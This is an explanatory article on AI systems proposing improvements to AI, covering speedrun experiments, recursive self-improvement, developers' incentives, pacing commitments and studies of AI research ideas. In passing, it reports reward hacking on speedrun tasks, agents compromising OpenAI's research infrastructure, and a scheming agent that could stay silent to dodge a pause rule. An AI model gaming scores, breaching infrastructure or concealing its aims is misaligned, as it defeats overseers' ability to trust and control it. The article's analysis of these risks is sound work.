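# Asking advanced AI systems how to make AI more capable

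## What it means to ask an AI system how to improve AI

An AI system that can read research papers and write code can also suggest ways to build better AI. Its developer (the company or research group that builds and trains it) can ask for suggestions, test them, and keep the ones that work and seem safe. A *proposal* is a change that an AI system suggests making to an AI system, or to how people build one, to raise capability or lower cost. *Adoption* is a developer's decision to use a tested proposal in a system it trains, runs or sells. Both are part of a larger and older subject, *recursive self-improvement*, in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement.

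The idea of asking AI systems how to improve AI dates from the 1960s, but the practice is recent. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

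### One proposal, from question to adoption

Suppose a researcher gives a model a training script and asks for ten ways to reach the same loss sooner. The script trains a small language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The *loss* measures how badly the small model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole test text. A loss of 3.28 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 1 in 27.

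In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 successive records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, as the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Researchers also give this task to AI systems. In one prompt from *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the model gets an existing script with its result and has to find a single change that both shortens training and lowers the final loss further below 3.28, where each 0.001 of loss counts as much as roughly 20 seconds of training.

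Some of the ten answers are eliminated before anyone runs them, because the script may already do what they suggest or because they would raise the score without achieving what it was meant to measure, for instance by shortening the text on which the script computes its loss. Researchers call this second kind of answer *reward hacking* and write rules against it into the task. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) forbids the model from changing the data files or the number of test tokens. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), where the score is the number of training steps, forbids running data through the network several times within one step and does not count merely lowering the step count in the settings as an improvement.

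Suppose answer seven survives, which is to rewrite the kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip) so that they fetch less from memory and do not compute the same quantity twice. The researcher makes the change or has the model make it, runs the script, checks that the loss still reaches 3.28, and records the time. She repeats the run a few times, because a gain of a second or two could be due to chance. In a real case, an AI system called Aster rewrote the kernels of the record script in this way, and *Aster* (2026) reports that the time fell from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds after eight iterations.

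The next contestant starts from the faster script, but no developer has yet adopted the change in a system of its own. Developers have adopted Muon, which a human contestant introduced in the third record. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to the model, and METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later used it. METR finds four records that credit an AI system alongside a human, including Aster's, and rates none as a deep idea or a breakthrough. It adds that recent human records look much the same, and that four cases are too few to distinguish the AI-assisted records from the human ones.

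### The improvement loop

Proposing, screening, testing and adopting a change, and then asking again, make up the *improvement loop*. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round of it in a form equivalent to

A(t+1) = R( A(t), F(P(A(t))) )

where A(t) is the system in round t. P generates a candidate change. F inspects or runs the candidate and returns it together with feedback, so it covers both screening and testing. R looks at the current system and at the candidate with its feedback, and settles what to retain. In the speedrun, P writes new kernels, F times the run, and R keeps the new script if it is faster.

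Zhou and colleagues consider a system that modifies itself, but a developer who asks for advice can use one model to perform P and improve a different system, A, as in the speedrun. The process is recursive only if an improved A later does the proposing.

A human or an AI system can carry out each step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts methods by who validates the change. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test score guides the process, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed describe methods with a human on the loop, though Chen and colleagues note that they can see only the industrial practice that companies publish.

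In practice, the steps can divide less neatly between person and AI. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. Karpathy wrote the goal, the limits and the stopping rule, then let an agent (a model that acts step by step with tools) work for two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent proposed and tested changes in 700 experiments and found 20 that shortened training. Karpathy then applied these together to a somewhat larger model and got an 11% speed-up.

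Someone also has to decide what to ask. Help Net Security reports that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, assess the results and decide on deployment, and that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026. The ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing is called *research taste*. A speedrun requires little of it because the organisers have already chosen the problem and the scoring method.

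### What a proposal can change

Developers train a large language model in two stages. *Pre-training* is the first, large training run on text, which gives the model its general command of language and facts. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes skills and behaviour, such as answering questions or writing working code. The *training recipe* is the algorithm, settings, data and architecture (the layout of the network) that developers use in these runs. The runs produce *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. A *scaffold* is the code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into an agent without changing its weights.

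A proposal can aim at any of these, or at the chips underneath. The times below are orders of magnitude.

| What changes | Example | Time to test | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level code | A kernel that fetches less from memory | Minutes to hours | At once |
| Scaffold | A new tool or a better prompt for an agent | Minutes to days | At once |
| Weights of an existing model | Further training on selected examples | Hours to weeks | When that training ends |
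| Training data | A different mix of text | Minutes on a tiny model, weeks on a large one | After the next training run |
| Training algorithm and settings | A new optimizer or batch-size schedule | The same | After the next training run |
| Architecture | A new attention mechanism | The same | After the next pre-training run |
| Chips | A new circuit design | Months, mostly in simulation | After manufacture, often years |

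The main divide in the table is between changes that need a new model and changes that don't. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, counts better prompting, better tool use, cheaper ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as changes that help immediately. A better pre-training algorithm helps only once the developer has trained another model with it. The paper estimates that a leading training run takes about three months and that frontier releases are one to two years apart.

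Developers test ideas on small models because they can't try every idea on a three-month training run. Their *experiment compute* is the computing power they have for testing ideas, as distinct from the final training run. Karpathy suggests that large laboratories let agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", as Kahn quotes him. Promotion is the weak step because results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The speedrun model has 124 million parameters (weights), and METR warns that what helps at that size may look very different from what matters at 100 billion or more. It cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Small tests can underrate those innovations and overrate tricks that only suit small models.

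### Three claims that can fail separately

The prediction that AI will speed up AI research in this way rests on three claims:

1. Developers will ask AI systems for proposals.
2. Enough of the proposals will work, and developers will judge them safe.
3. Adopted proposals will speed up the later ones.

A developer may decline to ask even when the answers would be good, because it fears leaks or has lost confidence in its own controls. For example, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning work (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring.

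A developer who asks every day may also find that few proposals help. In Karpathy's experiment, about one attempt in 35 led to a useful change. That rate is excellent when an experiment runs every four minutes or so, but it would be hopeless if each test took weeks. Whether enough proposals succeed therefore depends as much on how long tests take as on the quality of the ideas. A developer could also reasonably reject a proposal for safety reasons, for example if a new scaffold raised an agent's scores by giving it wider permissions.

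Developers may adopt proposals that work without speeding up later research. Karpathy's agent adjusted a different and much smaller model, as Kahn observes, so the 11% gain did not make the agent any better at research. Later proposals come faster only if the gains improve the systems that make them or free up compute for those systems' experiments. Researchers use *uplift* to mean the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research compared with no assistance. They use *returns to research*, written r, to mean the number of times software efficiency (roughly, capability per unit of computing power) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is low, ideas get harder to find faster than better tools can make up for. Retraining also adds delay, though Forethought tentatively concludes that this would slow an acceleration rather than prevent it.

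### Good, seed AI and the Gödel machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought this desirable, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

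Good's conclusion that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines depends mostly on how he defines such a machine. The conclusion does not follow for a *near-general system*, one that can do most kinds of research work but does not surpass the best human researchers across the board, because it does not meet the definition. Such a system might or might not propose better designs than its builders, and the way to find out is to ask it and test what it proposes. Good's word "could" also leaves open how many bad designs come with each good one.

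Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, added the idea of a *seed AI*. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces it to his writings of 2001 and 2007, where the system expands its capacity to improve as well as getting better at a task. *Recursive self improvement*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a seed AI as a system that people design specifically to gain intelligence this way. The entry lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder. Today's language models are neural networks and are not seed AIs in this sense, but they can write training code, so they can contribute without understanding their own weights.

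Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed such programs in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. According to Zhang and colleagues, he distinguishes three levels: code that alters itself without necessarily getting better, systems that improve within a fixed framework with diminishing returns, and systems that improve their own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues know of no deployed system that has convincingly reached the third level.

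The strictest version is the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help. According to his shorter account in *2006* (2007), the program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever it knows about its environment, and with a utility function, a formula for what it should achieve. A proof searcher then works through pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that running the program, which rewrites the code, would raise utility. The proof must show both that the new code is better than the old and that switching now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. On that basis, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

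So proof replaces screening and testing, and adoption follows automatically. Nobody knows how to do this for a training script, so people find out whether a new batch-size schedule will reach 3.28 sooner by running it. Present-day agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also rely on benchmark scores instead of proof, as Zhang and colleagues note.

### Advice on request and unasked self-rewriting

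An AI system can advise a developer on how to improve AI just by replying in text. It doesn't need access to its own weights, answering doesn't change it, and it makes no more proposals if the developer stops asking. A seed AI or a Gödel machine, by contrast, changes itself on its own initiative and without anyone's consent.

An AI system also needs less self-knowledge to answer a question about improving AI than to improve itself autonomously. Zhang and colleagues argue that complete autonomous self-improvement requires a system to recover and modify an adequate description of itself, and they find no evidence that current language models can do so. That may be right, but the researcher with the training script does not need the system to have this ability, because her question already includes a description of what to improve.

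The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others mean AI that pursues this goal fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that people have long practiced the first kind, using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, described the second kind, in which a system designs its successor, which designs the next, and so on.

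Intermediate cases may become common. Karpathy expects the large laboratories to run swarms of agents while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges". If a developer asks once, lets the agents propose and test changes for a month, and then merges whatever passed, it has taken advice only in a weak sense, because nobody there has read most of what the agents proposed.

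## Why developers would ask, and why they might hold back

A developer that asks an AI system how to improve AI commits itself to nothing, because it can ignore the answer. The case that developers will ask rests largely on this, together with the competition between them. It has four premises:

1. Asking costs little.
2. A proposal that works is worth a great deal.
3. Rivals can ask too.
4. A person can still refuse each answer.

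Let v be the value of a proposal to the developer that adopts it, which may be negative, and let c be the cost of asking and testing. A developer that had to adopt every proposal would get v − c and could lose badly. A developer that can refuse would adopt only proposals with positive v, so on average it would get E[max(v, 0)] − c, where E is the average over all the proposals it might receive. The most it can lose is c, so it should ask if c is small. This assumes that the developer can tell good proposals from bad ones and is free to act on that judgment.

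### How well the premises hold

Finding out which ideas work takes much more compute than asking for a list of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, observes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. At the success rate of Karpathy's agent, asking is worthwhile only if one useful change is worth more than 35 tests. Testing can also create a security risk, because an agent that tests its own proposals needs access to the developer's computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For a large developer, the risk of another such incident may be the biggest part of c.

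The value of a working proposal is easier to defend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks a long time in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A proposal that saved six weeks would be very valuable even if it weren't brilliant. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas on the level of the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) arrive years apart.

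But ideas may not be scarce. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, have come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If the queue is already long, another idea helps only if it is better than whatever would otherwise get the compute. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, similarly names data and compute as the bottlenecks in *RSI Is the New AGI*. I think this objection is right about requests for more ideas. It applies much less to other requests, such as which of 200 ideas to run first, or how to test them with a tenth of the compute. A good answer to the last question becomes more valuable as compute gets scarcer. So a developer with too many ideas has reason to ask different questions rather than stop asking.

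A developer that stops asking cannot assume that its competitors will stop too. But if competitors ask similar models the same question, they may get similar answers, and then nobody gains a lead. In that case developers ask mainly to avoid falling behind, a less attractive motive but probably just as strong.

The weakest premise is that a person can refuse each answer. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas to pursue, but at Anthropic human review of code has already become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This is useful because engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

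Even a very good check is likely to let an unsafe change through if there are enough proposals. Suppose one in every 500 changes that pass a check is unsafe. A developer who adopts 350 of them has about an even chance of adopting at least one unsafe change. The true odds could be worse, because a developer picks the proposals with the best scores, and some of those scores will come from reward hacking.

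Those who favour restraint worry most about changes that look safe. Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. OpenAI concedes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but it argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. This could help, since the system could propose better checks. However, the developer has to judge those checks too, and if it doubts the system, it has the same reasons to doubt the checks the system proposes.

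### Two developers and an uncertain proposal

Even a developer that judges risks correctly may adopt a proposal it would rather refuse. The following example shows how, with invented payoffs.

Developers A and B each have a proposal from their own AI system. A developer that adopts its proposal gains 2 points from cheaper and better models. If only one of them adopts, it also takes 4 points of business from the other. Each proposal has a probability p of being unsafe. If a developer adopts an unsafe change, both developers lose 20 points, because an accident at one also damages the other. With p at 15%, each adoption therefore loses each developer an average of 3 points. The table gives A's payoff first.

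| | B adopts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | −4, −4 | 3, −7 |
| **A refuses** | −7, 3 | 0, 0 |

A does better by adopting whether B refuses (3 against 0) or adopts (−4 against −7). The same holds for B, so both adopt and end up at −4, although both were free to refuse, which would have left each at 0. A developer with no rival would have refused, because the expected loss of 3 outweighs the gain of 2.

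Adopting changes a developer's own payoff by 6 − 20p whatever the other developer does, so each adopts if p is below 30%. If both adopt, each one's payoff changes by 2 − 40p, which is a gain only if p is below 5%. Below 5%, then, both adopt and both gain, while above 30% both refuse without needing an agreement. Between 5% and 30% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both adopt even though each would be better off if neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the real labs as being in this position.

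Now let A and B agree that both will refuse, and let each be able to check on the other. If B catches A adopting, B's best reply is to adopt too, which takes A from 3 to −4. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year and B finds out after a fraction d of it. Cheating then brings A

3d − 4(1 − d) = 7d − 4

which is positive only if d is greater than 4/7, or about seven months. Inspections that find a breach sooner make it in A's own interest to keep the agreement.

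This result holds only if B can win back the lost business once it adopts. If a head start were permanent, A would come out ahead however soon B found out, and the agreement would need someone with the power to stop A. Anthropic fears something like this, that a developer who continues while the others pause could take the lead.

The example also gives both developers the same p, but real developers disagree about it. Someone who puts p at 2% sees no dilemma. *RSI Is the New AGI* seems close to this view. It calls a global pause a bad idea, considers the fears behind it unrealistic at best, and favors improving fundamental technology as fast as possible. The payoffs also leave out everyone except A and B. If an accident also harmed the public, the highest risk at which adoption by both was worthwhile for society would fall below 5%, and A and B would have no commercial reason to account for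 this.

### What companies say they intend

OpenAI has published the most specific target. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. The Information, which reported these dates, called AI that does research to improve itself a "holy grail" for such companies. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher, unlike the intern, could set its own research questions. OpenAI kept the 2028 target when it announced the intern. It hopes for cheaper AI and for help with alignment and defences against dangerous systems, but says these reasons do not make *rapid* recursive self-improvement a goal.

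Elon Musk, who runs xAI, sounds less hesitant. The Los Angeles Times reports that in March 2026 he said each Grok model is built by the one before it, with less and less human involvement, and that the process might be fully automated by the end of the year and no later than 2027. The Japanese company Sakana AI has opened an RSI Lab, a research group devoted to self-improving AI. Microsoft has a different aim, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, calls "humanist superintelligence". He wants carefully limited systems and rejects an unbounded one with a high degree of autonomy. That would rule out a system that redesigns itself unsupervised, but it would not obviously rule out asking AI for proposals that people then review.

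These statements are decent evidence that companies want to ask, but poor evidence of when the answers will be good enough that people are no longer needed. Talk of self-improvement also attracts money. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest very large seed rounds (a start-up's first funding) went to companies working on self-improvement.

### Calls for a slower pace

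Some of the people who set these targets also want a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 signatures, including Pachocki's and Amodei's. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they asked for preparation for coordination, not a change to the present pace.

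Pachocki has both announced a date for an automated researcher and signed a request for the means to slow such work down. These actions are consistent if he believes he is in the middle range of the example, where each developer adopts but would prefer that neither did. The signatories describe a similar situation when they say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

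In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and safety researchers would have learned little from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal for pacing, which does not mean halting training, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

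Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases protects the public from misuse but does not slow the improvement loop, because an unreleased model can still propose and test changes inside the company.

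Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Both governments matter because Anthropic's own offer to pause depends on other countries. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It set out what this would take:

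- Several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.
- They would need to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

Anthropic admits that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, so d in the example could be long. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

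### Waiting periods and other advance commitments

A developer that doubts its future judgement can commit to limits before a tempting proposal arrives. Anthropic made a limited commitment of this kind on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work may go ahead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks as well.

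If a developer trained such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for about 8% of the time until the next one, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for about half. Researchers could presumably keep asking the previous model, so they would lose only the difference between the two models' advice. The gap between 14 and 90 days is about what one would expect from a company willing to give up a little alone and much more if its rivals must do the same. Parekh adds that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments and does not present them as permanent, which makes the commitment easy to undo when it would matter.

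Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is also in some tension with the June offer. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a concern that a verified pause including those states would address. Another is that any pause would delay the benefits of AI. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that bound all relevant parties. thezvi also doubts that risk reports and audits will have any force, and finds that evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised. Others reject pacing as too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,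 Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

A developer could also commit to act if a specific event occurs. For instance, it could promise to pause work for some months on any agent that urges the developer, unprompted, to scale it up, and to audit the agent during the pause. An agent that only answered a researcher's question would not trigger the pause. But a scheming agent that knew of the rule would keep quiet, so the developer could learn little from its silence.

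Any commitment has to cover enough of the research to slow it. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power it allotted to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models made up about 85% of the drop.

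## How AI research ideas compare with human ones

How an AI system's research proposals compare with the ideas of a developer's own staff depends heavily on whether anyone has tried the ideas out.

### Ideas judged on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison. They paid 49 researchers in natural-language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) $300 each to write a research proposal within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. All the proposals had to be about prompting, or getting better answers from a language model by changing the text it receives, because they planned to test the ideas later and prompting ideas are cheap to test.

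An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small trial, expert judges could not tell the rewritten human proposals from the AI ones. 79 researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

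The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in three statistical tests. Reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible and slightly more likely to work, but both differences could have been due to chance. The AI ideas scored 4.85 overall when the agent ranked them and 5.34 when one of the researchers chose among them by hand, compared with 4.68 for the human ideas. This suggests that human judgment improved the AI's list.

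The human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers' scores were also inconsistent. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed only 56.1% of the time about which ideas belonged in the top quarter and which in the bottom, where guessing would give 50%. An idea's overall score correlated strongly with how exciting reviewers found it (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

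Asking the agent for more ideas soon stopped helping because it increasingly repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct.

### The same ideas after testing

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one proposal, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without being told which. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Each researcher wrote a short paper, and the work took 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the results.

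| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Whether the human ideas ended up better is less certain. The human projects had significantly higher excitement, effectiveness and overall scores if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but none of the differences is significant if each project counts once, which is more cautious because reviews of the same project are not independent.

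Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, so the fall in scores probably isn't due to how the ideas were selected. If they had tested only the top-rated ideas, the scores would have dropped anyway, because some of those ideas would have been rated highly only because a reviewer was generous.

A more likely explanation is that reviewers who see only a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once reviewers had results, they could see when a method barely beat a simpler one. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

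Some AI proposals also required more work than one person could do in three months. One, about adapting a model's answers to different cultures, included ratings by native speakers, which were a major reason reviewers found the idea exciting. The researcher who carried it out had a language model rate the answers instead, and a reviewer then complained that without manual evaluation it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out does not change the result, so overambitious plans explain only a little of the fall.

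On most measures, an idea's score before testing was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The AI ideas that seemed most exciting before testing tended to seem less exciting afterwards. A developer would learn little from having experts rank untested proposals like these. The results may differ for proposals about training recipes, since all of these were about prompting, and with models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

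### Newer models against published papers

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six recent models with published research in four areas. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature as researchers, and 18% at matching their ideas. Their proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the researchers' work but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts compared AI proposals with 2026 papers in a blind review, the AI proposals were furthest behind on expected success. In 2024, reviewers had rated AI ideas at least as likely to work as human ones.

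Part of this reversal must come from the change in the human ideas used for comparison. The writers in 2024 mostly offered ideas they had just thought of, whereas a published paper usually contains an idea that survived testing. The researchers may have dropped several others that failed, and a fairer comparison would include those.

Matching is also a strange test of originality, because an original idea is one that nobody else is about to publish. *HindSight* (2026) checked 200 AI-generated ideas against later papers and found that the ideas a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match one (a correlation of −0.29). The paper concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that only sound novel. That may be so, but some ideas may have gone unmatched because they were original. *IdeaTaste* has better evidence on this point, because its experts gave the lowest ratings to the AI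 proposals that no human paper shared. If the models had been finding good directions that people had missed, some of those proposals should have been rated highly. But the experts were again judging the ideas without seeing them carried out.

Models cannot yet replace these experts as judges. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had active researchers make over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI ideas, then had 14 models judge ideas too. The models' preferences differed from the researchers', especially about feasibility. Their mistakes also seem to depend on what they are judging. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), model-written reviews of papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviews. Disagreeing with experts is a smaller fault than it sounds, because the experts of 2024 agreed so little with one another,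 and a better test of a judge is whether the ideas it prefers turn out to work.

### The next step in a research session

Most research decisions are smaller than choosing a project, and Anthropic tested its models on some of these. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

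Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher could have done better, so the 64% is not evidence that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Two equally good researchers would each look better on moments chosen for the other's mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges this and repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. On those moments, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

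The two results together give a rough idea of how the models would do over a whole session. Suppose that a fraction q of the moments in a session are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moves, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Its suggestion would then be better in

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all cases. This is more than half only if q is above about 68%, so researchers would have to be going astray at more than two moments in three. Anthropic gives no estimate of q, but good researchers probably do better than that.

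Another problem is that the judge, a Claude model, may prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The low score on the strong moments suggests it didn't simply favour Claude. But the judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. At a detour, it was comparing a known mistake with an untested idea, and Si and colleagues found that untested AI ideas look better than they are.

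The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative than either figure alone because both models faced the same moments. Anthropic considers the rise an early signal and suggests that research taste may be just another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement over a whole project. The study took one central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. One question was how the personas that a language model adopts are structured and how people can control them. The other was how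 to detect when a model for tables of data has been given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs (the chips that run the experiments) and full web access.

The researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and ability to run hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments without trouble. They also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

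The agents' problems began when early experiments failed. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Another AI agent reviewed both agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. In response, both narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

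The agents were better at proposing ideas than at deciding what to do with them. A researcher who had asked only for hypotheses would have received some good ones. But the agents could not tell a bad idea from a good one that had been badly tested, which an agent running a project alone has to do regularly. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon a first conclusion.

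Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper rather than report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand, and the median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

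To check whether the scaffold was at fault, the team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. This time the agent found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small, and again made no new contribution. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model because Anthropic restricts what it will do in frontier AI research.

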